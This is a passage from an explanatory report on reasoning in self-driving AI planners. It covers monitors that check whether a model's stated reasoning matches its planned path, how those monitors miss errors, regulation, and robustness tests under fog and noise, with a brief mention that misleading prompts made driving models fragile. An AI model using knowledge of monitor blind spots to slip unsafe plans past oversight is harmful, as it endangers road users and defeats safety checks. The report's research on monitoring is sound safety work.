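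At the red light, the requirement might be that the car is never past the stop line while its lane's light is red. Plan A breaks this requirement at its fourth waypoint, which is two metres past the line. A monitor that examines only the current scene would detect the violation after the car had crossed, so preventing it requires a graph of the scene that the plan leads to. This check would apply to the waypoints themselves, whereas SafeAuto's logic checks only an action proposed in words. According to the paper, its method of comparing graphs still needs a suitable alternative for use while driving.

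Other monitors predict how nearby road users will move. Yu and colleagues cite Argus, which checks an end-to-end planner's trajectory against those predictions and switches to a backup controller if it finds a hazard.

Like SafeAuto's logic, all of these monitors depend on detection. A monitor that relies on the planner's detector will miss whatever that detector misses, while one with its own detector might still detect the light.

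### When a trace is sound enough to check against

Engineers have to write outside rules in advance, but a reasoning trace describes what the car should do in the current scene. Yu and colleagues therefore propose using the trace as a specification for the trajectory. This makes sense only if the trace is sound.

To find out how often it is, they collected 150 pairs of traces and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5, which they ran in the AlpaSim simulator. They then judged each trace against the scene without looking at the trajectory. A reliable trace had to meet three criteria:

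| Criterion | Requirement | Example of a failure | Traces that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Every fact used to justify the manoeuvre is accurate and visible | Keeping distance from a "lead vehicle" that is in the next lane | 43 |
| Safety | The manoeuvre would be safe and lawful in the real scene | Nudging left towards an oncoming car | 7 |
| Coherence | The facts plausibly justify the manoeuvre | Yielding to a merging vehicle by moving into its lane | 6 |

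Fifty traces (33.3%) were unreliable, and six of those failed two criteria. In Mayumu and colleagues' study, only 9% of an earlier Alpamayo model's outputs named something that wasn't there. The grounding criterion is stricter because a trace also fails if it places a real vehicle in the wrong lane or makes a claim that the images don't support.

Reliability depended heavily on the manoeuvre. A trace can appear in two rows below, because it may state one decision about speed and one about steering:

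| Stated manoeuvre | Reliable traces |
|---|---|
| Keep the lane | 61 of 75 (81%) |
| Hold a set speed | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Follow the vehicle ahead | 40 of 52 (77%) |
| Search for a gap | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| Change lanes | 16 of 42 (38%) |
| Yield | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Accelerate to overtake | 3 of 10 (30%) |

The model does well when the relevant facts are clearly visible, but worse when it has to work out how the lanes connect or whether there is room to move. The trace is therefore least usable for manoeuvres such as lane changes, where an extra check would be especially useful.

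These rates don't describe ordinary driving, because the team chose the scenes for variety. One person labelled most of the pairs. A second person independently labelled ten pairs and agreed with the first on the reliability of nine.

### Comparing a sentence with a path

Of the 100 reliable traces, 26 did not match the trajectory. Annotators counted a mismatch if the trajectory contradicted, left out or clearly departed from the stated manoeuvre, for example by slowing down instead of stopping.

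This judgement is hard to automate because the trace refers to lanes and other vehicles, while the trajectory lists positions relative to the car's starting direction. On a bend, a monitor with only these coordinates could misclassify lane keeping as a lane change and reject a correct "keep lane" decision.

The team's best monitor, called lane-aware, gets lane centre lines from a detailed map. It picks the available route closest to the car's planned path and calculates how far each waypoint is from that route's centre line. This distance is zero for a car that stays in the centre of its lane, even on a bend. The same calculation confirmed that Alpamayo had nudged left around the bin in the earlier example.

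A separate AI model, the judge, then scores from 1 to 5 how well the path fits the trace, and the monitor raises an alarm at 1 or 2. The team tested four judges with and without the lane information. F1 would be 1 for a monitor that caught every mismatch and raised no false alarms:

| Judge | Raw coordinates: mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | F1 | With lane information: mismatches caught | False alarms | F1 |
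|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22 | 28 | 0.58 | 23 | 16 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 16 | 0.62 | 21 | 7 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 0.61 | 21 | 4 | 0.82 |
| Jev 1.14 | 21 | 28 | 0.56 | 23 | 22 | 0.65 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. With lane information, even the small Qwen model did better than Opus 5.5 did without it. The team also adapted the judges' instructions and examples to the lane information, so the gain reflects both changes.

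Some errors remain. Qwen rejected one "stop" because the car was still creeping at a few centimetres per second. The judges also had no data on other vehicles, so they had to guess from the car's own speed whether it was keeping its distance.

A simpler monitor without a judge looks up phrases in the trace and matches them to movements such as "gentle decelerate". It caught only nine of the 26 mismatches and raised 13 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.38. The team modelled it on the check that NVIDIA used to reward consistency in RL post-training. NVIDIA's check may have been more accurate during training than this monitor was, because Alpamayo 1.5 had already learned to satisfy a check of this kind, and the mismatches that remained were probably the ones such a check tends to miss.

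### Mismatches as a warning of danger

Seven of the 26 mismatched trajectories were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 that matched (3%). The percentages are uncertain because only nine plans were unsafe, but a difference this large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand such samples, if the pairs are independent. A mismatch is a warning even if the trace had no influence on the path, because when a path disagrees with a sound description of what to do, something is probably wrong with the path.

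However, 19 of the 26 mismatches were harmless, so even a perfect consistency monitor would raise more false alarms than useful ones. The table compares the lane-aware monitor with two that don't use the trace. One raises an alarm if another road user is within the area the car could reach in two seconds. The other, SelfOracle, reacts to unfamiliar camera images. The last column covers 15 more unsafe plans with reliable traces, which the team picked from hazardous or unusual scenes:

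| Monitor | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | Safe plans flagged (of 91) | Extra unsafe plans flagged (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-aware, Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | 7 |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 7 | 38 | 10 |
| Two-second area | 4 | 33 | 4 |
| SelfOracle (better version) | 3 | 16 | 1 |

The consistency check did better here, but the two alternatives are basic. AlpaSim doesn't supply the traffic-light states and road boundaries that stronger outside monitors such as Argus need. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a model's own reasoning is a better standard than outside rules.

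The evaluation also overstates the consistency monitor's performance because people had already removed the unreliable traces. Among all 150 pairs, 17 trajectories were unsafe, and eight of those came with traces that the team had excluded. The monitor caught seven of the remaining nine, or 41% of all 17. A car has no human annotator to filter its traces, and the team leaves automatic filtering to future work.

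The model's stated reason and its plan can match even when both are wrong. If Alpamayo misses the red light, writes "Keep speed since the road is clear" and drives through the junction, its text and path agree. A sound trace can also match a dangerous path, as it did in five of the 15 extra cases, because a short phrase like "nudge left" leaves much of the path unspecified.

Training for consistency can weaken a check that compares the text with the trajectory. The more closely the trajectory follows the text, the more likely it is that one perception error will affect both, and the less the comparison can reveal. In Foutter and colleagues' idealised model, where the text fully determines the trajectory, the two would never disagree. An outside monitor with its own detector doesn't have this weakness, so a consistency check is better as an addition to outside rules than as a replacement.

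### Speed and the cost of a false alarm

Alpamayo produces a new plan ten times a second. The phrase-matching monitor takes about 2 milliseconds but is the least accurate. With lane information, Jev takes about 0.1 seconds, because it returns a probability for each score instead of writing text. DeepSeek takes 3.75 seconds, in which the car in the red-light example would travel 30 metres, well past the stop line. Qwen takes 30.5 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. The team has no timings for Opus 5.5, the most accurate judge. Successive plans overlap, so a monitor may not need to check every one, but most of these judges are still too slow to prevent an imminent mistake.

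The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the car responds to them. A false alarm does little harm if the car only saves the plan for later review, but sudden braking on a clear road can cause a collision. If the lane-aware monitor reacts only to the lowest score, 77–88% of its alarms are correct, depending on the judge, but it catches only 27–42% of mismatches. Waiting for two alarms in a row has a similar effect. With Qwen as the judge, this raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

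The team scored the alarms on recorded plans and never let them act on the car. Whether they would make driving safer is unknown. (A change in the stated reasoning may also warn of sensor trouble, as *Lost in Fog* suggested.)

### What regulators ask developers to show

In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They must also monitor its performance on the road and equip each vehicle with a data recorder.

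One of the two texts, UN Regulation 185, is not yet final. The United Nations' official notification (2026), dated 30 July, gives participating countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. The other text is a global technical regulation. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, says each signatory is expected to start adopting some or all of it into national rules.

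Both texts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to an official session report reproduced on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations (*Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A safety case consists of claims, arguments and supporting evidence (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). European Union rules also require a description of how the logic of the automated driving system (ADS) works. The original version of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) asks for the "means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined". This requirement covers the design as a whole, not the reason for each decision.

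The British transport research organisation TRL compares the data recorder to an aircraft's black box. The recorder stores time-stamped events, including the braking and signalling that the automated system initiated, so that investigators can reconstruct what the car did before and after an incident. An April 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. These records show what happened and how the car responded, but not why the planner chose that response.

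The official summaries of the UN rules neither require written reasoning nor exclude it as evidence. A developer could include traces in a safety case, but their value would depend on the claim they are meant to support. Driving tests are better evidence that the car stops at red lights, and a trace alone proves little about whether it stops because the light is red. Editing the light in recorded images to see whether the plan changes would be stronger evidence of the cause, and that works for an imitation-trained planner too. Traces would be more useful for supporting a claim about a consistency monitor, provided the developer also measured how many unsafe plans the monitor catches and how often it raises false alarms.

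After an accident, a stored trace could help investigators even though it might not give the true cause. They could compare it with the recorded images and find, for instance, that the model had described a red light as green. The car would have to save the trace at the time, because running the model again might produce a different one, as it often did in Mayumu and colleagues' tests.

More specific guidance on how to demonstrate compliance is due for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). In October 2026, Japan asked the UN working group to consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. Its paper, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, cites limited visibility into decisions and difficulty in reproducing behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. These concerns apply both to driving VLAs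 and to planners trained by imitation alone. The working group plans to produce intermediate drafts of amendments to the rules by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, according to its timetable on GlobalAutoRegs.

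## Robustness in rare, disturbed and simulated traffic

Good explanations can help investigators after a crash without making crashes less likely. To test whether reasoning or rules make driving more robust, researchers would need to run two planners through the same difficult situations many times. Both planners would have the same network, recordings and sensors, but only one would have the reasoning or rules. NVIDIA came close to this design in its own closed-loop test of Alpamayo-R1, which used 75 scenes and found fewer road departures but almost no change in close encounters. Other teams have met only some of these conditions.

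### Turning the reasoning down

Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, removed the reasoning from a finished model, Alpamayo 1.5, without retraining it. At each step from random noise to the finished path, Seo and Joa calculated the direction of change twice, once with the reasoning trace in the input and once without it, and combined the results:

$$v=v_{\text{without}}+w\,(v_{\text{with}}-v_{\text{without}})$$

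A weight $w$ of 1 leaves the model unchanged, and 0 removes the trace. If the trace changes a value's direction from −1 to −3, a weight of 0.5 gives −2.

They then let the model drive in 300 ten-second AlpaSim scenes. It passed a scene if it stayed on the road and caused no front or side collision:

| Weight on the reasoning | Scenes passed | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (removed) | 243 | 21 |
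| 0.5 | 254 | 10 |
| 1 (normal) | 252 | 13 |
| Chosen at each step by a controller | 262 | 7 |

The reasoning may have helped a little, but the model drove each scene only once per setting. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of nine passes about a third of the time and a gap of eight collisions about a sixth of the time. The model had also always been trained with a reasoning trace, so an input without one was unusual. A model trained without reasoning might do better than 243.

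The model did at least as well with the reasoning trace at half weight as at full weight. In open-loop tests, halving the weight reduced the error by 10%, and removing the trace reduced it slightly. In one scene, the trace called for a lane change that the road didn't allow, and the unmodified model followed it away from the recorded path. It therefore seems that the traces contain useful information but the model sometimes follows them too closely. The controller did best, but it had also been trained on recorded paths to learn which weights worked, and this may explain part of its advantage.

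### Which kinds of reasoning help

Shang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *DynVLA*, trained versions of one model that differed in what they produced before the trajectory. This is a well-matched comparison, but the results come from NAVSIM, where the model makes a single plan:

| Produced before the trajectory | NAVSIM score | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6 | 0.20 s |
| Written scene description | 85.3 | 3.04 s |
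| Named manoeuvre | 86.0 | 0.43 s |
| Predicted camera image | 86.3 | 2.29 s |
| Predicted movement | 87.2 | 0.37 s |

Writing the scene description took almost three seconds and didn't help. Scene descriptions didn't improve EMMA's planning either. The most useful addition was a short series of learned codes for how the car and its surroundings would move. Engineers can turn these codes back into pictures of the expected future, but the codes contain no written reasons. After RL post-training, their advantage over adding nothing grew from 1.6 to 3.0 points. None of the versions wrote a causal explanation like Alpamayo's, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from better text.

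A poor training method can also make reasoning look more necessary than it is. Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *NoRD*, trained a driving VLA with no reasoning text at all. It scored only 76.7 on NAVSIM, and the usual form of RL post-training raised this to just 77.2. The cause turned out to be a detail of the training formula, which divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation:

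$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model tries a sharp turn twice, crashing once (reward 0) and succeeding once (reward 1), and drives a straight road twice, getting 0.9 and 1.0. With the division, both pairs become −1 and +1, so a trivial difference counts as much as a crash. Without it, the values are ±0.5 for the turn and ±0.05 for the straight road. Dropping the division raised the score to 85.6, a gain several times larger than any effect of reasoning in the table above. The model still scored below AutoVLA, which was trained on more than twice as much data.

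### Rules in place of copied speeds

*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest equivalent test for rules. Its planner imitates the expert's path but not the expert's speed. A network scores a range of possible speeds for collision risk and for the ability to stop at red lights and stop signs. The car then chooses among the speeds that pass every check, or brakes if none does.

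For lights and signs, the training scores come from the braking needed to stop from speed $v$ within distance $d$:

$$a_{\text{req}}=\frac{v^2}{2d}$$

A car travelling at 8 metres per second, 18 metres from the line, needs to brake gently, at 1.8 metres per second squared, to stop in time. If it is only 5 metres away, it needs to brake at 6.4 metres per second squared, which is close to an emergency stop. The score falls from 1 to 0 as the required braking rises from a comfortable level to the maximum.

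The team fitted this design to three existing planners and tested them on Bench2Drive:

| Planner | Imitated speed | Scored speed |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 45.8 | 74.3 |
| VAD | 42.4 | 75.0 |
| TFv6 | 94.7 | 92.3 |

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues think the difference comes from the expert each model learned from. UniAD and VAD learned from a driver trained by reinforcement learning, which braked at different points when it repeated the same scene. TFv6 learned from a rule-based program that behaved identically each time. Copying a consistent expert works well, so explicit criteria help more when the expert is inconsistent. Human drivers are inconsistent too, so the UniAD and VAD results may be the better guide to real data.

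The rules don't account for the whole gain, because the team also replaced the network's planning component. When the team put the new scores into UniAD's original planning component, its result on ten test routes fell from 45.1 to 40.5. The result rose to 59.4 with the new component and to 75.2 after further changes, such as training on slightly shifted paths. The team reports no version of the new component that imitates speeds.

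This design is also easier to inspect than plain imitation, because the scores determine the speed. If the car runs a red light, an engineer can check whether the traffic-light score allowed that speed. But as with SafeAuto's predicates, a network predicts the scores while the car drives, and its predictions can be wrong.

### Where planners without language stand

On Bench2Drive, a planner without language has a clear lead. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, introduced TFv6, which learns by imitation. They also tested it on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 simulated routes of about two kilometres each:

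| Planner | Language model | Bench2Drive | Longest6 v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFv6, camera, lidar and radar | No | 95.2 | 62 |
| TFv6, cameras only | No | 91.6 | 43 |
| DynVLA | Yes | 88.3 | |
| HiP-AD | No | 86.8 | 7 |
| SimLingo | Yes | 85.1 | 22 |

VLADriver-RAG, the retrieval system described earlier, scored 89.1 on Bench2Drive. The table shows that a planner can rank at the top without using language. It doesn't establish that language makes driving worse, because the planners also differ in their sensors and training data.

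Much of TFv6's improvement came from changing the expert. In CARLA, the expert program is given the position of every road user, including those the cameras can't see. If it brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the student has to connect the braking with something else in the image, which can lead to causal confusion. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues limited the expert to what the student could see and made it drive more cautiously when visibility was poor. With the same network and amount of data, an earlier version of the planner improved from 22.5 to 34.1 on the long routes. Better demonstrations can therefore correct some wrong reasons for braking even if the model never states a reason.

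Bench2Drive is a limited test of robustness. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out that each route is only about 150 metres long and has one hazard, in towns that the models saw during training. On routes averaging 12 kilometres in an unfamiliar town, TFv6 scored 4.0 out of 100 on a measure adjusted for distance. It scored 14.7 after training in that town, while a rule-based expert with full knowledge of the scene scored 58.5.

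The gap is much smaller on NAVSIM. DynVLA scores 91.7, compared with 90.0 for DriveDPO, a planner without language, and 94.8 for human drivers. *NativeDrive* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists UNIVERSE, a planner built on a video-generation model, at 91.0. Some papers report higher figures by generating six plans and picking the best with the benchmark's own score, which is not available on the road. NativeDrive gets 93.8 this way but 88.8 with a single plan. In their survey, Tang and colleagues decline to rank results from different papers because the inputs, test sets and definitions of the measures vary.

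Waymo's end-to-end benchmark focuses on rare events, such as construction zones and debris on the road, which make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. According to *HERMES* (2026), it contains 4,021 segments, or about 12 hours of driving. Human raters graded three trajectories for each scored scene. A planner receives the grade of a trajectory that its five-second plan closely matches, and loses points as the plan moves further away. This is fairer than ADE because it can reward a safe alternative to what the driver did, but the planner's output is never used to drive the car.

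On the hidden test set, Alpamayo 1.5 with Seo and Joa's controller scored 8.135, the best published result. DriveMA-4B came next with 8.079, and RAP, which appears to use no language model, scored 8.043. These gaps are small, but the whole range of scores is also narrow. On the validation set, a small network with no camera images scored 7.31 and the human drivers scored 8.10. When Seo and Joa reduced the weight on the reasoning to a quarter in 358 of the validation scenes, Alpamayo 1.5's score fell from 8.24 to 8.14, so here the traces helped slightly.

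A model that scores well on short plans can still drive unsafely in rare situations. *OpenLongTail* (2026) tested Alpamayo in closed-loop simulations of complex junctions, cyclists, unusual vehicles and roadworks. Alpamayo R1 crashed in 58.8% of the scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 61.1%. These percentages are consistent with 10 crashes in 17 scenes and 11 in 18, so the rates are very uncertain, but neither model looks robust.

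Self-play may help more than either explanations or demonstrations. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) presents a planner that learned by driving among copies of itself, without any human examples. It scored 70.9 on InterPlan, a set of rare interactive situations, compared with 63.7 for the best earlier imitation planner. However, the planner received exact maps and object positions, so it didn't have to recognise the scene from cameras.

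### Fog, glare and noise

Sensors can also fail in ordinary traffic. For *Lost in Fog*, the study of disturbed images described earlier, Abhinaw Priyadershi and Jelena Frtunikj of NVIDIA also measured how far Alpamayo R1's plans were from the recorded drives. They applied each disturbance to all the cameras at once. On clean images, the ADE over 6.4 seconds was 2.00 metres, compared with 6.32 metres for a baseline that continues straight ahead at the current speed. That baseline is easy to beat, and the study includes no imitation-trained planner for comparison.

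The last two columns of the table show how well a changed explanation worked as an alarm for a large shift in the planned path:

| Disturbance | ADE | Explanations changed | Large shifts caught | False alarms among small shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 2.01 m | 18% | 79% | 4% |
| Moderate noise | 2.07 m | 35% | 60% | 11% |
| Heavy noise | 2.16 m | 45% | 62% | 19% |
| Severe noise | 2.30 m | 53% | 63% | 27% |
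| Dark images | 2.06 m | 39% | 64% | 13% |
| Bright images | 2.06 m | 32% | 73% | 10% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 17% | 77% | 4% |
| Dense fog | 2.09 m | 34% | 60% | 10% |

The average error rose by at most 0.30 metres. It rose most when the car was stopping for a signal or following another vehicle, situations where small errors can matter a lot.

The average shifts in the planned path given earlier, 21.82 metres when the explanation changed and 4.13 metres when it didn't, aren't distances on the road. The formula combines the shifts at all 64 waypoints into one number:

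$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{64}\lVert \hat p_k-\hat p'_k\rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat p_k$ and $\hat p'_k$ are the clean and disturbed positions of a waypoint. If every waypoint moves by one metre, $D$ is 8 metres, so the typical shift was about 2.7 metres per waypoint when the explanation changed and 0.5 metres when it didn't. Converting to metres per waypoint doesn't change the ratio of 5.3 to 1.

### Why the explanation may not be the cause

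Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe the link between changed explanations and changed paths as a correlation, since a disturbed image may change the text and the path separately. Stronger disturbances change more of both, which could account for the correlation of 0.99 across the eight types of disturbance.

The link also appears within each type of disturbance, so severity can't fully account for it. In light fog, the shift was 13.5 times larger when the text changed. But some clips may be more ambiguous than others, so a little fog is enough to change both outputs. The random noise that starts each trajectory may also contribute. The researchers reset the random seed before every run, but if the model draws that noise after writing the text, an explanation of a different length could change the noise and therefore the path. A better test would disturb the images while forcing the model to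 keep its original explanation.

They did test what happened when the model wrote no explanation, by cutting its text off after one token. The average error rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres. In this test, plans were more accurate with reasoning, by as much on clean images as on disturbed ones. But they were no more resistant to severe noise, which added 0.22 metres to the error both with reasoning (from 2.01 to 2.23) and without it (from 2.31 to 2.53). The researchers acknowledge that cutting off the text may have disrupted the model in other ways. Seo and Joa removed the reasoning trace from the newer Alpamayo 1.5 by a different method and found no such open-loop benefit from reasoning.

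### Using a changed explanation as an alarm

Over all eight disturbances, the explanation changed in 65% of cases where the plan shifted by a large amount. Treated as an alarm for large shifts, a changed explanation was correct 83% of the time. A random alarm would be correct 44% of the time, because 44% of all the disturbed plans had large shifts. The alarm worked best in mild noise and light fog, and much less well in severe noise, when drivers would most need it.

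The study calls a shift unsafe if $D$ exceeds 5 metres, which is only about 0.6 metres per waypoint. Such a shift isn't necessarily dangerous, since a car that slows down in fog has a good reason to depart from its clear-weather plan. Dark images changed 39% of the explanations but raised the average error by only 0.05 metres.

The alarm also requires a clean version of the same image, which a car in fog doesn't have. If it did, it could compare the two planned paths directly, without using an explanation, and an imitation-trained planner could do the same. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest instead comparing explanations from one moment to the next, or training a small classifier to recognise suspicious ones, but they have not yet tested either method.

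The model generated the statement "the lane ahead is clear" with about the same confidence whether the images were clean or badly degraded, so the degradation could not be detected from the wording.

### Mistakes that come with language

Any planner can miss an obstacle or react to a false one, but a driving VLA can also write a false statement and then plan from it. In the VLADriveBench simulations, Nguyen and colleagues counted how often the models' reasoning traces mentioned things that weren't there. With a pedestrian in the lane more than 20 metres ahead, 72% of ORION's traces did so, compared with 21% for Alpamayo R1 and 19% for Alpamayo 1.5. When a traffic light less than 10 metres away was red and ORION mentioned it, ORION gave the wrong colour 46% of the time. About one in seven of the ORION traces the team inspected contradicted itself.

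Alpamayo 1.5 describes fewer nonexistent objects than ORION, but these errors may do more harm because its driving follows its text more closely. Nguyen and colleagues suggest detecting false statements before they reach the planner, or limiting their influence on safety-critical decisions. Seo and Joa's controller is one way to limit that influence, and it had the fewest collisions in their test.

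Errors also come from the text that people or other software give to a model. *Lost in Fog* cites RoboDriveVLM, a benchmark with five kinds of corrupted prompt and six kinds of corrupted sensor input, on which driving models were fragile when the prompts were misleading.

Most driving benchmarks don't check whether a model's actions match its stated reasoning. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces a dataset for testing this, which pairs rare scenes from south-west Germany with reasoning from experts.

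### What crash records can show

Waymo publishes comparisons of its driverless cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. Crashes on public roads are the most direct evidence of safety, but these comparisons cover the whole service, including its sensors, maps, software, backup systems and choice of streets. They can't show how much any reasoning model contributes. Because the baseline is human drivers, even a very low crash rate wouldn't show that reasoning is safer than imitation. Waymo's researchers tested their reasoning model, EMMA, only on recorded drives, so those results don't show whether reasoning is safer either.

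To isolate the effect of reasoning, a company would have to run two versions of its software, one with reasoning and one without, on the same streets and publish the crash rate for each. Serious crashes are rare, so this would take a long time. If injury crashes happened once per million miles, each version would have to drive about 350 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference between them. Simulation can produce dangerous situations much more often, but the results carry over to real roads only if the simulated images and road users are realistic enough.
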